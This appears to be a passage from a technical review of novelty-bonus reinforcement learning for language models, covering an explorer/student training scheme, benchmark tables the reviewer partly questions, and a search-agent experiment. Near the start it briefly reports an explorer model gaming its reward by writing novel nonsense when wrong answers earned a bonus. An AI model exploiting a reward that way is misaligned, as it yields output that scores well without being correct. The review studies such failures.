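1. Train an explorer, starting from the current model, with a reward for correctness plus a novelty bonus on correct answers only.
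2. Keep the explorer's correct solutions that stay within the length limit and don't repeat themselves in loops. Choose the shortest for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the current model, the student, on these solutions.
4. Train the student by reinforcement learning with no novelty bonus.

The student becomes the starting model for the next round. It never receives a reward for novelty or inherits the explorer's parameters. Training became unstable when the explorer also received a bonus on wrong answers, because it could increase its reward by writing novel nonsense.

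The baseline is DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. All methods except the longer DAPO run used 300 reinforcement learning updates. The table shows the reported pass@1 / pass@64 in per cent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
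| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

According to these figures, adding the bonus directly to DAPO slightly lowers both scores, while using separate explorers raises pass@64 by 6 to 12 points over DAPO. But two rows of the table can't be treated as measurements without an explanation, because they follow patterns that independent training runs would practically never produce. DAPO with the novelty bonus scores three quarters of the way from the base model to DAPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, for example, the pass@1 scores are 43.42 for the base model, 45.63 for DAPO and 45.08 for DAPO with the bonus.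 The longer DAPO run scores halfway between DAPO and the one-round method. Both patterns hold to within 0.01 points for all three models and all seven values of k.

Some other evidence supports the claim that a direct bonus does harm. Punjwani and Goldblum report that mathematics scores also fell in three further runs with different seeds, and that the bonus pushed the model below its starting level on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction following. On AIME 2024, DAPO with the bonus gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.5 for plain DAPO, so more variety alone did not produce better results.

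It is harder to tell whether novelty explains the students' gains. On AIME 2024, leaving out either the filtering or the final reinforcement learning reduced the score from 52.8% to just under 50%, slightly below DAPO. The paper doesn't describe a run of the same procedure with the novelty weight set to zero. Such a run would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning on short, correct solutions. There is also a limit to how much exploration helps. At the highest novelty weight, the explorer gave 23.6 different answers per problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than plain DAPO.

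### A search agent that gained nothing from the bonus

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a novelty bonus on a model that uses a search tool. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on 100 others that need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The model had 64 attempts at each question, with at most five searches per attempt.

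The base model solved 77 questions at least once. Training with a plain reward for correct answers raised this to 81, with five questions gained and one lost. Another training run added 0.1 to the reward whenever an attempt retrieved a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The resulting model solved 78, with four gained and three lost.

This comparison is weak evidence against the bonus, because a memory conflict on the computing cluster stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. The plain run had also reached only 78 at step 850, so the two may have scored the same at the same step. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative, not definitive. Even the plain run's improvement, with five questions gained and one lost, could easily be due to chance.

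A bonus might have had little to add because the base model already produced about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts, so finding new searches was not its main difficulty. The plain run mostly changed how the model reasoned about the documents it found, which a bonus for retrieving new documents does not directly reward. This bonus also rewarded wrong answers, unlike the unlikeliness reward and the explorer's bonus.
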